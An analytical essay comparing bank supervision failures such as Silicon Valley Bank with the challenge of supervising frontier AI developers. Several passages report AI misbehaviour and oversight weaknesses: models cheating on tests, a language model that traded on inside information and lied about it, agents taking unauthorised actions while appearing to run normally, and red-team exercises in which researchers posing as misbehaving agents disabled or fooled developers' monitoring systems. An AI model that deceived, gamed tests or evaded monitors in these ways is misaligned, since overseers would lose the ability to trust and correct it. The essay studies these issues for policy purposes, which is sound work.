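SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. Borrowers were very likely to repay these, but the bonds lose value when interest rates rise. Tarullo reports that their average duration was 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by about 6%. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised rates by three-quarters of a point at four meetings. SVB reported $15 billion of equity at the end of the year, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion. Its deposits were 94% uninsured,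 compared with about 45% for the industry, so most of its depositors had good reason to run if they became worried.

The Federal Reserve's scheduled hours for supervising SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, even as the bank grew, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a copy of a press summary of the review. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* adds that officials had placed SVB in the group of banks that received the least examination effort. The Federal Reserve also found that its total supervisory staff fell by 3% from 2016 to 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

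Supervisory effort then rose steeply, and staff spent more than 20,000 hours on SVB in 2022. PwC cites this figure from the review to argue that examiners wasted their time on process, but so many hours also mean that supervisors did not lack contact with the bank in its last year.

The Federal Reserve supervises banks more intensively once they pass a certain size. In July 2018, after Congress had loosened the law for midsize banks, it raised that threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion. It later estimated that the higher threshold delayed stricter supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Supervisors also hesitated to prepare the bank for stricter supervision, because senior officials did not want them to impose large-bank standards early.

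SVB crossed the Federal Reserve's new threshold for large banks in February 2021. The Federal Reserve had no plan for the handover and assembled a new team only afterwards, expanding it from about 8 people to 20. The old team stayed on until July to finish its annual ratings, and officials in Washington then gave the new team an extra six months for its first ratings under the large-bank system. Those ratings arrived in August 2022, eighteen months after SVB crossed the threshold. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, also found that supervisors had not adapted to SVB's growth and had handled the handover badly.

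SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. About half concerned information technology, data security or outside vendors. Six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk, which supervisors issued less than four months before the bank failed. The table shows how long supervisors took to deal with the main weaknesses. The date for governance comes from the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG is the bank's parent company).

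| Weakness | When supervisors recognised it | Formal findings | What happened to the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and risk management | Late 2021 by the new team, though the old one had noted problems | May 2022 | Cut to "deficient" in August 2022 |
| Liquidity | November 2021 | November 2021 | Cut from "strong" to "satisfactory" in August 2022 |
| Interest-rate risk | 2020 examination | November 2022 | Bank failed before the cut was final |

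The main failure on interest-rate risk was that supervisors misunderstood it, even though SVB's bond holdings were public and bank analysts knew about them. Supervisors apparently took comfort from the bonds being safe from default, and did not see how much cash the bank would lose if it had to sell them. They noted weaknesses in three successive examinations but only offered advice. One standard measure of stable funding also misled them by counting most ordinary deposits as dependable, which made SVB look well protected even though a few large, nervous customers held much of its money.

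In April 2022, SVB's own model showed that the bank was over its limit for interest-rate risk. Managers responded as JPMorgan had, by changing the model. They altered its assumptions about how long depositors would stay. Tarullo says it is hard to imagine a clearer warning, and criticises the supervisors for not taking tough action.

On governance and liquidity, by contrast, supervisors understood a good deal but acted slowly. In November 2021 they decided that the bank's liquidity problems were fundamental. But the bank had received a satisfactory rating in July, and staff doubted that they could reasonably change it so soon. In 2022 they began to prepare an informal enforcement agreement covering risk management, liquidity and other weaknesses. More than seven months later, when the bank failed, they still had not delivered it.

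On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on bond sales and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. The first day's withdrawals were more than 30 times the daily average in the 2008 runs on Washington Mutual and Wachovia. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days and Wachovia about $10 billion over 8, or a little over $1 billion a day each.

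No examination could have responded to a run this fast. The supervisors' chance to act came in the two or three years before it, when SVB's weaknesses were growing slowly enough for them to keep up. Many of the AI scenarios that worry people also involve sudden harm after a longer period in which warning signs accumulate. SVB's failure suggests that supervision has to work during that earlier period, and that supervisors can waste it even with a large team and a long list of findings.

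The Federal Reserve's review is unusually frank, but the Fed was judging itself. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, from the think tank American Action Forum, points out that the Fed blamed the regulatory changes of 2018 rather than inflation and its own interest-rate increases. The rate increases did cause the bond losses, but they do not excuse the supervisors, whose job includes assessing a bank's exposure to interest rates.

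### Why supervisors hold back

Tarullo argues that such failures come from the way supervision works, and would recur even under leaders who wanted it to be strict. The first reason he gives is political, that almost nobody lobbies for less lending in good times. When regulators proposed guidance on commercial property loans in 2006, members of Congress from both parties attacked it as a threat to growth. Over 500 banks failed in the following years, many of them after large losses on such loans.

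Outsiders also find it much easier to see excessive supervision than weak supervision. A bank will complain if it thinks an examiner has been too harsh, but if the examiner has missed something, usually nobody knows until a shock exposes it years later. Senior officials inside the agencies have the same problem, because they can't follow most of what their examiners do. In 2022 the Federal Reserve's own staff in Washington rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "strong" and praised the new SVB team.

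Tarullo's most original point is that lists of priorities can discourage examiners from pursuing new risks. Because senior officials can't watch their examiners closely, they tell them which risks to check. Each new concern joins the list, and examiners learn that working through it is safest for their careers. An examiner who spends time on an unlisted danger may neglect a listed one, and may look foolish if superiors reject the concern. Tarullo says that supervisors he has asked over the years mostly agree. A bank is unlikely to fail on their watch, but they face the consequences of departing from official priorities immediately. As a result, examiners may criticize minor matters in detail and say nothing about a new threat. SVB fits this pattern well, and the Federal Reserve's 2021 report on risks across the banking system did not include interest-rate risk or liquidity among its top risks.

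This seems more worrying for AI than for banking. A list of known dangers works fairly well if most dangers have occurred before, but AI gains new abilities every few months, so many of the important risks would be missing from last year's list. Updating the list more often would help only if someone were free to look for risks that aren't on it.

These cases show that supervisors can fail badly when a bank changes fast, but not how often supervisors succeed. Inquiries follow disasters, so they rarely cover the banks that supervisors rescued early, and hindsight makes decisions look worse. Tarullo accepts both points and notes that studies of larger samples suggest on the whole that supervision makes banks safer.

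### What the reforms did about speed

Defenders of bank supervision can reply that it learns from its failures. After 2008, regulators rebuilt the rules for trading risk. After SVB, the Federal Reserve said that its staff would escalate problems sooner, according to *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. The Fed's inspector general recommended a quicker way to move growing banks into large-bank supervision (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a clearer procedure for escalating concerns. These changes mostly target the part of supervisory lag that caused much of the delay at SVB, the time it takes to decide and act.

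But the reforms were slow. The Federal Reserve's head of supervision did not expect changes to capital and liquidity rules to take effect for several years. One change would make more banks count falls in the market value of certain securities against their capital. Regulators proposed it in July 2023, dropped it, and proposed it again in March 2026, three years after SVB failed.

After hundreds of savings banks failed in the 1980s, Congress tried to make supervisors act promptly by requiring them to take specified steps as a bank's capital fell below set levels. This rule removes much of their discretion to delay, but it works only if reported capital reflects the danger to the bank. SVB's official capital ratios stayed well above the minimum throughout, so the rule never required supervisors to act.

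There is also evidence that supervisors repeat the same mistakes. According to the Federal Reserve's SVB review, an earlier inspector general's review of 35 banks that failed between 2009 and 2011 found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not forced changes in time. Tarullo finds that the 2023 reports repeat much of the Federal Reserve's internal criticism of its work before 2008.

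Since 2025, American regulators have loosened bank supervision. The Federal Reserve has announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30% and has restricted reviews that compare one practice across several banks. It has also changed its ratings so that a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if its governance is deficient. In August 2022, seven months before SVB failed, the Federal Reserve rated the bank's capital and liquidity satisfactory and its governance deficient, so SVB would apparently have counted as well managed under the new system.

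## What examiners need to know and why they lack it

The expertise gap is the difference between the knowledge needed to judge a system and the knowledge its supervisors have, even when they have full access to information. JPMorgan's risk reports showed that its investment office had exceeded its limits hundreds of times, and Silicon Valley Bank's bond holdings were public. In both cases, supervisors had alarming facts and misjudged them.

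One way to tell a lack of expertise from a lack of information is to consider what a better-qualified reader would do with the supervisor's file. If she would reach a different conclusion from the same papers, the supervisor lacked expertise. If she would ask for a document that isn't there, the supervisor lacked information. A legal right of access can supply the missing document but not the expertise. The two problems also make each other worse, since an examiner has to understand a business to notice that something is missing.

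### Four kinds of knowledge

An examiner of a frontier developer would need several kinds of knowledge, and a supervisor would have to get them in different ways.

| Kind of knowledge | How a supervisor can get it | How long it probably lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical theory | Hire from universities | Many years for statistics, less for particular training methods |
| Practical experience of training large models | Hire from the companies that do it | A year or two without practice |
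| Knowledge of one company's own systems | Learn on site | Until the company rebuilds them |
| Judgement about what is normal | Examine several companies | As long as the industry's habits last |

An examiner who knew the theory would understand, for example, why a year without problems is weak evidence of safety. Practical experience is harder to find. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) count only a handful of companies that develop frontier systems. Most people who have trained such a model have therefore worked for a company that the supervisor would examine.

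A skilled outsider can learn useful things about a company's systems within weeks. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour, in a project published in March 2026. Posing as a misbehaving agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and that current models would therefore find it very hard to do the same. In October, METR (2026) reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, also in three weeks. These people already knew how to attack such systems, and a generalist would presumably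 need much longer.

Examiners learn what is normal by comparing cases. The share of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits that were uninsured looks alarming only to someone who knows the usual share at other banks. Likewise, METR could call GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of cheating unusually high because it had tested other models with the same software. Outsiders can have more to compare than insiders do. For a risk report published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, while an engineer at one of these companies would normally see only that company's models.

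### Staffing at the banking agencies

American bank supervisors are losing experienced people. The FDIC's staff fell by 20% in 2025, from over 6,300 to just over 5,000, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). Of those who left, 593 accepted a government-wide resignation offer and 289 took early retirement or a buyout. Another 797 people, 17% of the remaining staff, can retire in 2026. Earlier reports had found early-career examiners leaving at a higher rate than retirees, according to American Banker's *FDIC struggling with attrition, unresolved workplace issues*.

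The government wanted a smaller workforce in 2025, so better pay would not have prevented most of that year's losses. The FDIC had been expanding since the bank failures of 2023 when presidential directives froze hiring, then allowed one new employee for every four departures. The FDIC withdrew more than 200 job offers to examiners, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank Examiner Shortage Looms Amid Changing Risk Landscape*. New examiners train for three years, so the agency can lose people much faster than it can replace them. If the AI time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow 512-fold in those three years.

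The Federal Reserve's planned 30% cut would reduce the Board's supervision and regulation division in Washington from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Fed's Bowman moves to reduce bank-supervision unit by about 30%*, 2025). Michael Barr, formerly the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says the cut will "erode supervisors' ability to be forward-looking" (American Banker, *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*). The OCC is still large, with 3,138 employees, about two-thirds of them examiners (OCC, 2026).

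The FDIC replies that it has fewer banks to supervise and will have enough examiners to carry out every full-scope examination the law requires. That may well be true, but the law sets how often examiners visit, not how much they understand. At banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, the agency's proposed cuts for 2026 would mean fewer targeted reviews and fewer of the dedicated examiners who get to know one bank well.

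Bank examiners already have to deal with AI because banks use it. In June 2026, three unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that AI was moving far faster than regulators usually learn and write rules, and that formal guidance could soon be out of date. Their account, in The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, describes examiners who are still mostly gathering information. They ask banks where they use AI in higher-risk work such as lending, what data it can reach, who has authority to shut it down, and what the bank would do if a supplier's system failed.

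### The evaluators of AI companies

The organisations that assess AI developers are much smaller than the developers themselves. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. The OCC once had more resident examiners at JPMorgan alone than METR has staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

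Funding for evaluators is growing quickly, however. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC compares this with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, though the commitments may be spread over several years. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding.

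More money will not help much if evaluators can't get enough time with a model. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An expert with four days may judge a model no better than a less expert person with a month.

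### Can a regulator ever catch up?

The case for saying that a regulator of frontier AI can never catch up rests on four premises:

1. AI companies pay experts far more than a government can.
2. People learn to judge frontier models by training and running them, which takes computing power that only the companies have.
3. The companies keep their most important methods secret.
4. Those methods change faster than outsiders can learn them.

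If all this is true, a regulator will always know less than the companies it supervises. Schuett and colleagues accept much of this. They assume regulators have limited expertise, and that developers can pay much higher salaries and offer researchers unrestricted access to models. They still recommend close oversight, and want governments to urgently build their own expertise.

Governments could narrow the pay gap with special pay scales. Congress already lets the banking agencies set pay outside the scale that covers most federal employees. The OCC gets about 94% of its money from levies on the banks it supervises, according to the Treasury Department, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. That budget is about $440,000 per employee, which covers offices, travel and technology as well as pay.

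*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. It estimates this at $10 million to $50 million per company. That would pay for about 20 to 110 people per developer at the OCC's cost per head, or considerably fewer at AI companies' salaries. This would be a respectable team by the standards of bank supervision, so the cost of staff alone does not make the task hopeless. Governments would probably attract theorists most easily. METR, which relies on donations, says it has hired excellent researchers from top PhD programmes, but few new PhDs have trained a frontier model.

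Supervisors are unlikely to train a frontier model themselves, so lack of computing power is a serious obstacle to learning how to build one. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power, and developers already give METR free access to their models. METR acknowledges that this arrangement gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. A supervisor with legal powers could demand the same access. To gain experience of training, it could send staff to work at a developer for a while or borrow a developer's engineers. Borrowing would work best if the engineers examined a company other than their employer, though that company might object to showing a competitor's staff anything.

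Secrecy mainly keeps information from examiners, and the law can largely solve that, as it has for the OCC. But secrecy also widens the expertise gap, because universities can't teach methods that nobody has published. It can discourage employees from talking to outsiders too. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Developers also have reason to be cautious about sharing secrets with small organisations. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

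Speed is the hardest premise to answer. A supervisor that hires experts for life will find that their practical experience goes stale, however well it pays them. Fixed-term recruitment from industry treats this knowledge as something to replace regularly. Suppose it loses half its value every h years after a recruit leaves a developer. If recruits serve for T years and their start dates are evenly spread, the average value across the team is

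(h / (T ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

as a share of what a new recruit brings. With h equal to one year, a team on two-year terms keeps 54% on average and a team on four-year terms only 34%. The true rate of decay is unknown, and shorter terms have a cost, since people would leave just as they had come to know a company's systems and what is normal across the industry. A sensible supervisor would probably combine short-term recruits from industry with permanent staff who keep the other kinds of knowledge.

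Rotating examiners between companies involves a similar trade-off. It teaches them what is normal and makes them less likely to grow attached to one company, but with each move they lose some of what they had learned about the last one. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must.

Contracted experts can fill a gap faster than recruitment can. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to evaluate models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI's main business is providing training data for AI, so it had a commercial interest in the industry it would test. In Europe, METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the most capable models.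 Founders Pledge, a charity that funds other non-profits doing such work, says the office lacks the capacity to enforce those rules itself. A regulator without that capacity may have nobody who can judge the contractor's work. Schuett and colleagues want regulators eventually to be able to make the main assessments without outside help.

### Recruits who think like the industry

All these remedies except training bring in people from the industry or close to it, and critics can object that such people will share its outlook. Their financial interests are easier to deal with. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who come from AI companies may still own shares they can't sell for some time, and that some assessors may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. A supervisor could require recruits to give up such shares, bar them from examining their former employer, and make them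 wait before returning to industry. But long waiting periods would discourage applicants, especially for short terms.

Outlook is harder to regulate because it need not involve bad faith. An engineer who sees models cheat on tests every week may stop finding it alarming. Social ties matter too. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts will probably have come into contact with the industry during their careers.

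But people who have worked at AI companies do not all think alike. Some of Anthropic's researchers left in 2026 and said publicly that they feared the technology threatens human existence. A regulator might attract too many such recruits, and developers would then complain of bias against them. Excluding insiders would leave the regulator with almost nobody who had trained a large model. The regulator could instead pair insiders with people from other dangerous industries. Bloomfield came to AI evaluation with experience of nuclear safety, where he would have learned different ideas about how much evidence a safety claim needs.

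### Asking questions the company must answer

A regulator that always knew less than the companies could still supervise them, because it would not have to build the models. Schuett and colleagues argue that it is much easier to judge whether a safety practice is adequate than to specify one in advance. On this view, a supervisor needs to ask good questions, and the company's engineers have the hard job of answering them convincingly.

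METR did something like this in 2025 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. It gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). But METR's questioners were experts and had test results to compare with the answers. METR also warned that extending the approach would take considerable work as models improved.

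The method fails if the examiner can't tell whether a fluent answer is a good one, as when the OCC accepted JPMorgan's reassurances about the London Whale trades. It also fails if the company doesn't know the answer. If an examiner had asked OpenAI's engineers about the unauthorised traffic in May 2026, they would probably have given an honest but mistaken reply. In fields where a model outperforms every human expert, the examiner and the company may both be unable to check the answer unaided.

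An examiner also has to know what to ask. Sometimes this takes little expertise, as when JPMorgan's measured risk suddenly fell. But finding the faulty formula in the bank's new model required someone to open the spreadsheets and understand the calculation.

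## When the technology changes what is being supervised

Examiners take most of their questions from a list of known risks. If a risk on the list grows between visits, examiners who return sooner will catch it sooner. But a technology can create a danger that fits none of the supervisor's categories. Extra visits then achieve little, because the examiners ask the same questions each time.

Suppose each visit has a probability p of revealing a problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n visits reveals it is

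1 − (1 − p)^n

If a problem is on the supervisor's list of questions and each visit has a 30% chance of finding it, going from one visit a year to four raises the chance of finding it that year from 30% to 76%. If the questions barely touch the problem and each visit has only a 1% chance, even monthly visits will find it just 11% of the time. The supervisor would do better to change the questions, which raises the chance that each visit finds the problem.

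One way to tell a known risk from a new kind of risk is to ask whether the supervisor's existing measures would worsen as the danger grew. Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to interest rates was a known risk, since the bank's own model showed it rising past the limit. With a new kind of risk, the existing measures stay flat or even improve.

### Banks' models and the rules about them

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models that banks use to make decisions. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2011). The inputs could be matters of judgement, but the output had to be quantitative.

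The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the bank to change it. They wanted banks to keep an inventory of their models, document them well enough for an outsider to follow, and review each one at least once a year. They also divided validation, which is checking that a model performs as expected, into three parts. The table applies these three parts to a typical bank model and to a hypothetical AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence.

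| Part of validation | A model that predicts loan defaults | An AI agent that settles customers' disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Reviewers check the statistical theory and the choice of variables | No theory predicts in detail how the agent will behave |
| Ongoing monitoring | Staff watch for changes in borrowers and products | The supplier may change the model too |
| Outcomes analysis | Staff compare predicted defaults with actual ones | A letter or a refund is not an estimate, so there is no later figure to compare it with |

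The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that validating generative AI before deployment is "nearly impossible" because suppliers update it continuously and staff apply it to problems the developers never anticipated. That claim is too strong for an agent with one narrow job, which a bank can test on past cases. It is more persuasive for a general assistant that thousands of employees use as they like.

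The three agencies replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but loosens much else:

- A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, which leaves out simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules.
- The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
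- The annual minimum is gone, and the frequency of validation depends on such things as the model's purpose and how often it changes.
- A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, with extra controls.
- Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

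A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI. The agencies say they excluded these systems because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They tell banks to use their own risk management to choose controls. Simpler forms of AI remain covered. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI.

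Excluding these systems because they are new is odd, since supervisors usually watch new activities more closely. But the definition in the 2011 guidance already fitted them poorly. A language model met it when producing a credit score, but arguably not when writing to a customer. The guidance merely advised rigorous controls for methods outside its definition.

### Bowman's speech on Claude Mythos

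In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, a speech published on 1 May 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and applied it in unintended ways. She argued that fast-changing technologies may need a different approach, and that the pace of change "reinforces the need for adaptable supervisory guidance and expectations".

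Her main example was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software. A bank could use it to repair its systems, and an attacker could use it to break in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had already called the largest banks together to discuss the model, and banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access to it.

Bowman promised that regulators would follow developments, warn banks about them and regularly review their own approach with advice from the industry. She announced no new requirement for Mythos, and she asked which parts of model-risk management should apply to AI without answering the question. Supervisors therefore still had to decide what an adaptable approach would require of a bank.

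Mythos also shows why the choice of category matters. Model risk arises when a bank bases decisions on a model's output, but an attacker with Mythos could harm a bank that uses no AI. Cybersecurity examiners do have a category for such attacks, so this is mostly a known risk that has grown. More frequent checks and faster repairs should help.

An AI agent inside the bank may be harder to classify. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes a danger that conventional technology controls may miss: an agent that keeps running normally while it takes unauthorised actions. A control that checks only whether the system is working would show no problem, however often examiners reviewed the results.

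### Could AI make financial crises faster?

AI might also change the markets around a bank. Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, two economists, argue in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that AI compresses financial crises from days or weeks into minutes or hours. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In a crisis, banks stop trying to maximise profit and try to survive, which can mean selling assets or withdrawing money before others do.
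2. AI systems can digest the news and adjust a bank's positions within seconds.
3. Each system watches the others' trades and may treat a sale as confirmation that something is wrong, so one sale leads to more.
4. Many banks buy systems from the same few suppliers, with overlapping training data and similar goals, so the systems tend to reach the same conclusion at almost the same moment.

The paper also predicts that these AI systems will smooth out small fluctuations in calm markets while making extreme moves more likely. This would mislead anyone who measures risk by ordinary volatility. Suppose a $100 million portfolio normally moves by about 2% a day. If the moves follow a bell curve, its one-day value at risk at 99% confidence is roughly 2.33 × 2%, or $4.7 million. If AI halves the everyday moves, the figure falls to $2.3 million. A crash that happens one day in a thousand would hardly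 affect it, even if AI had made that crash more likely or more severe. The newer capital rules, which use data from a period of market stress, would reduce this error.

The support for each part of the argument differs. Danielsson and Uthemann infer the faster timeline by reasoning. Their essay builds on their earlier academic papers but contains no model or data that measures it. Similar systems will plausibly move together for the same reason that human traders with the same risk limits sell together, but how closely is conjecture. The essay cites an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model told to obey securities law traded illegally on inside information and lied about it. This is evidence that instructions can fail to control such a system, but not that a group of them would cause a crash.

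The argument also depends on banks letting AI move large sums without a person's approval. A bank that required approval would react more slowly, although the paper predicts that competition will push banks away from requiring it. And crises can speed up without AI, as the run on Silicon Valley Bank showed.

Even so, the scenario points to two weaknesses in supervision that do not depend on whether a crisis takes ten minutes or ten hours. One, the paper suggests, is that the liquidity coverage ratio, which is based on assumptions about withdrawals over 30 days, may not protect a bank that uses AI to run its treasury. The bank could own enough liquid assets to cover a month of withdrawals and still be unable to sell them in an afternoon when every other bank is selling.

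The other weakness is that examiners look at one bank at a time. Ten banks' AI systems could each pass every check and still be dangerous together because they are nearly the same. The April guidance advises banks to consider whether their models share assumptions or data, but this applies only to models within one bank. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to track which suppliers each bank uses and how far the industry depends on a few of them. They also propose direct links between supervisors' and banks' AI systems. Tracking suppliers is probably the more useful first step, because it would be worth doing even if Danielsson and Uthemann are wrong about the timeline.

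Officials and politicians share some of the concern. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, and a senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage within six months, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The next month, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that AI agents searching for risk on customers' behalf could start a run on banks, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. These concerns are reasons to investigate the scenario, but they are opinions rather than evidence for it.

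### Tests that stop measuring

Supervisors of AI developers would have another problem, because the benchmarks that track capability can stop being useful between two annual reviews. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, appeared in March 2026. The best model then scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

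In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the test, depending on the software around it. The lower score comes from the standard set-up that the foundation uses to compare models fairly, and the higher one from a set-up with features that OpenAI designed to help its model manage long tasks. A supervisor should use the lower score to compare companies, but give more weight to the higher one when judging what the model can do when skilled people use it. By the higher score, the test remained difficult for less than six months.

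FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult math problems, lasted a little longer. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

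Once models have saturated a test, the supervisor can no longer measure what the test covered, just as it would have no measure for a new kind of risk, and running the same test every week would not help. Someone has to write a harder test, check it for errors and establish how people perform on it. A supervisor that started this work only after the old test stopped being useful would have no measure until the new one was finished, so it should probably have the next test ready while the current one still works.

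### AI that develops AI

The work inside AI companies is also changing. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude had "led", under human supervision, 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution.

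OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security (September 2026).

An outside test found a similar division of labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general failure rate, but they suggest that agents can write the code without producing sound research, and the 80% figure covers only the code.

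If AI were greatly accelerating research, capability should be rising faster too. Evidence up to September 2026 shows no sustained doubling of the pace across the industry. The leading score on Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024. Over the same period, Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. Perhaps code was never the main constraint, or perhaps further progress has become harder and AI is offsetting the added difficulty. The main contrary evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, but it covers only one company.

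Supervisors would have to adapt even if the pace stayed the same. Findings about management and controls usually assume that people do the work, so an examiner asks who made a change, who approved it and whether the approver had time to read it. Suppose AI triples the number of changes while a company keeps ten reviewers. Reviewers then have a third as much time for each change, but an examiner who only counts reviewers won't notice. If the company also uses AI to review the changes, the examiner needs to know whether the reviewing model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes that the model writing the changes makes.

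### Do principles age better than rules?

A common response to fast change is to regulate by broad principles and avoid details that will go out of date. The history of model-risk guidance partly supports this approach. The principle of effective challenge has survived since 2011, while the agencies dropped the minimum of one model review a year, and the old definition of a model never clearly covered an AI agent's actions.

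But a principle can remain in place even when nobody knows how to apply it. To challenge a loan model effectively, a bank needs a statistician who did not build it. For an AI agent, the principle leaves the bank to decide who is qualified, how many situations they should test and what to do when the supplier won't explain how the model works.

The OECD blog post *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* describes the same problem in finance. Financial rules in OECD countries generally apply whatever technology a firm uses, yet many countries find it hard to explain how a "human in the loop" should work in practice or to set thresholds for fairness. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has looked at this through a programme in which firms test AI in live markets and the regulator reviews their methods. It found that AI agents can take too many paths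 for firms to test them all before deployment. Firms often rely on human control instead, which is a limited way to check everything an agent might do.

The OCC attempted some of this interpretation on 4 November 2026, six and a half months after it excluded generative and agentic AI from the model guidance. It issued a framework for its examiners with 16 components that cover matters such as an agent's permitted uses and how to shut it down. The law firm Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the framework follows an executive order in using the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.

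The framework's most useful idea is to classify AI by the possible consequences of its actions, its independence and the quality of human oversight, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can make payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe points out that changing an agent's permissions can therefore change its risk even if the model stays the same. Under the framework, checking a system once may also not be enough when its supplier can alter it. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that this problem can arise without any change to the bank's contract.

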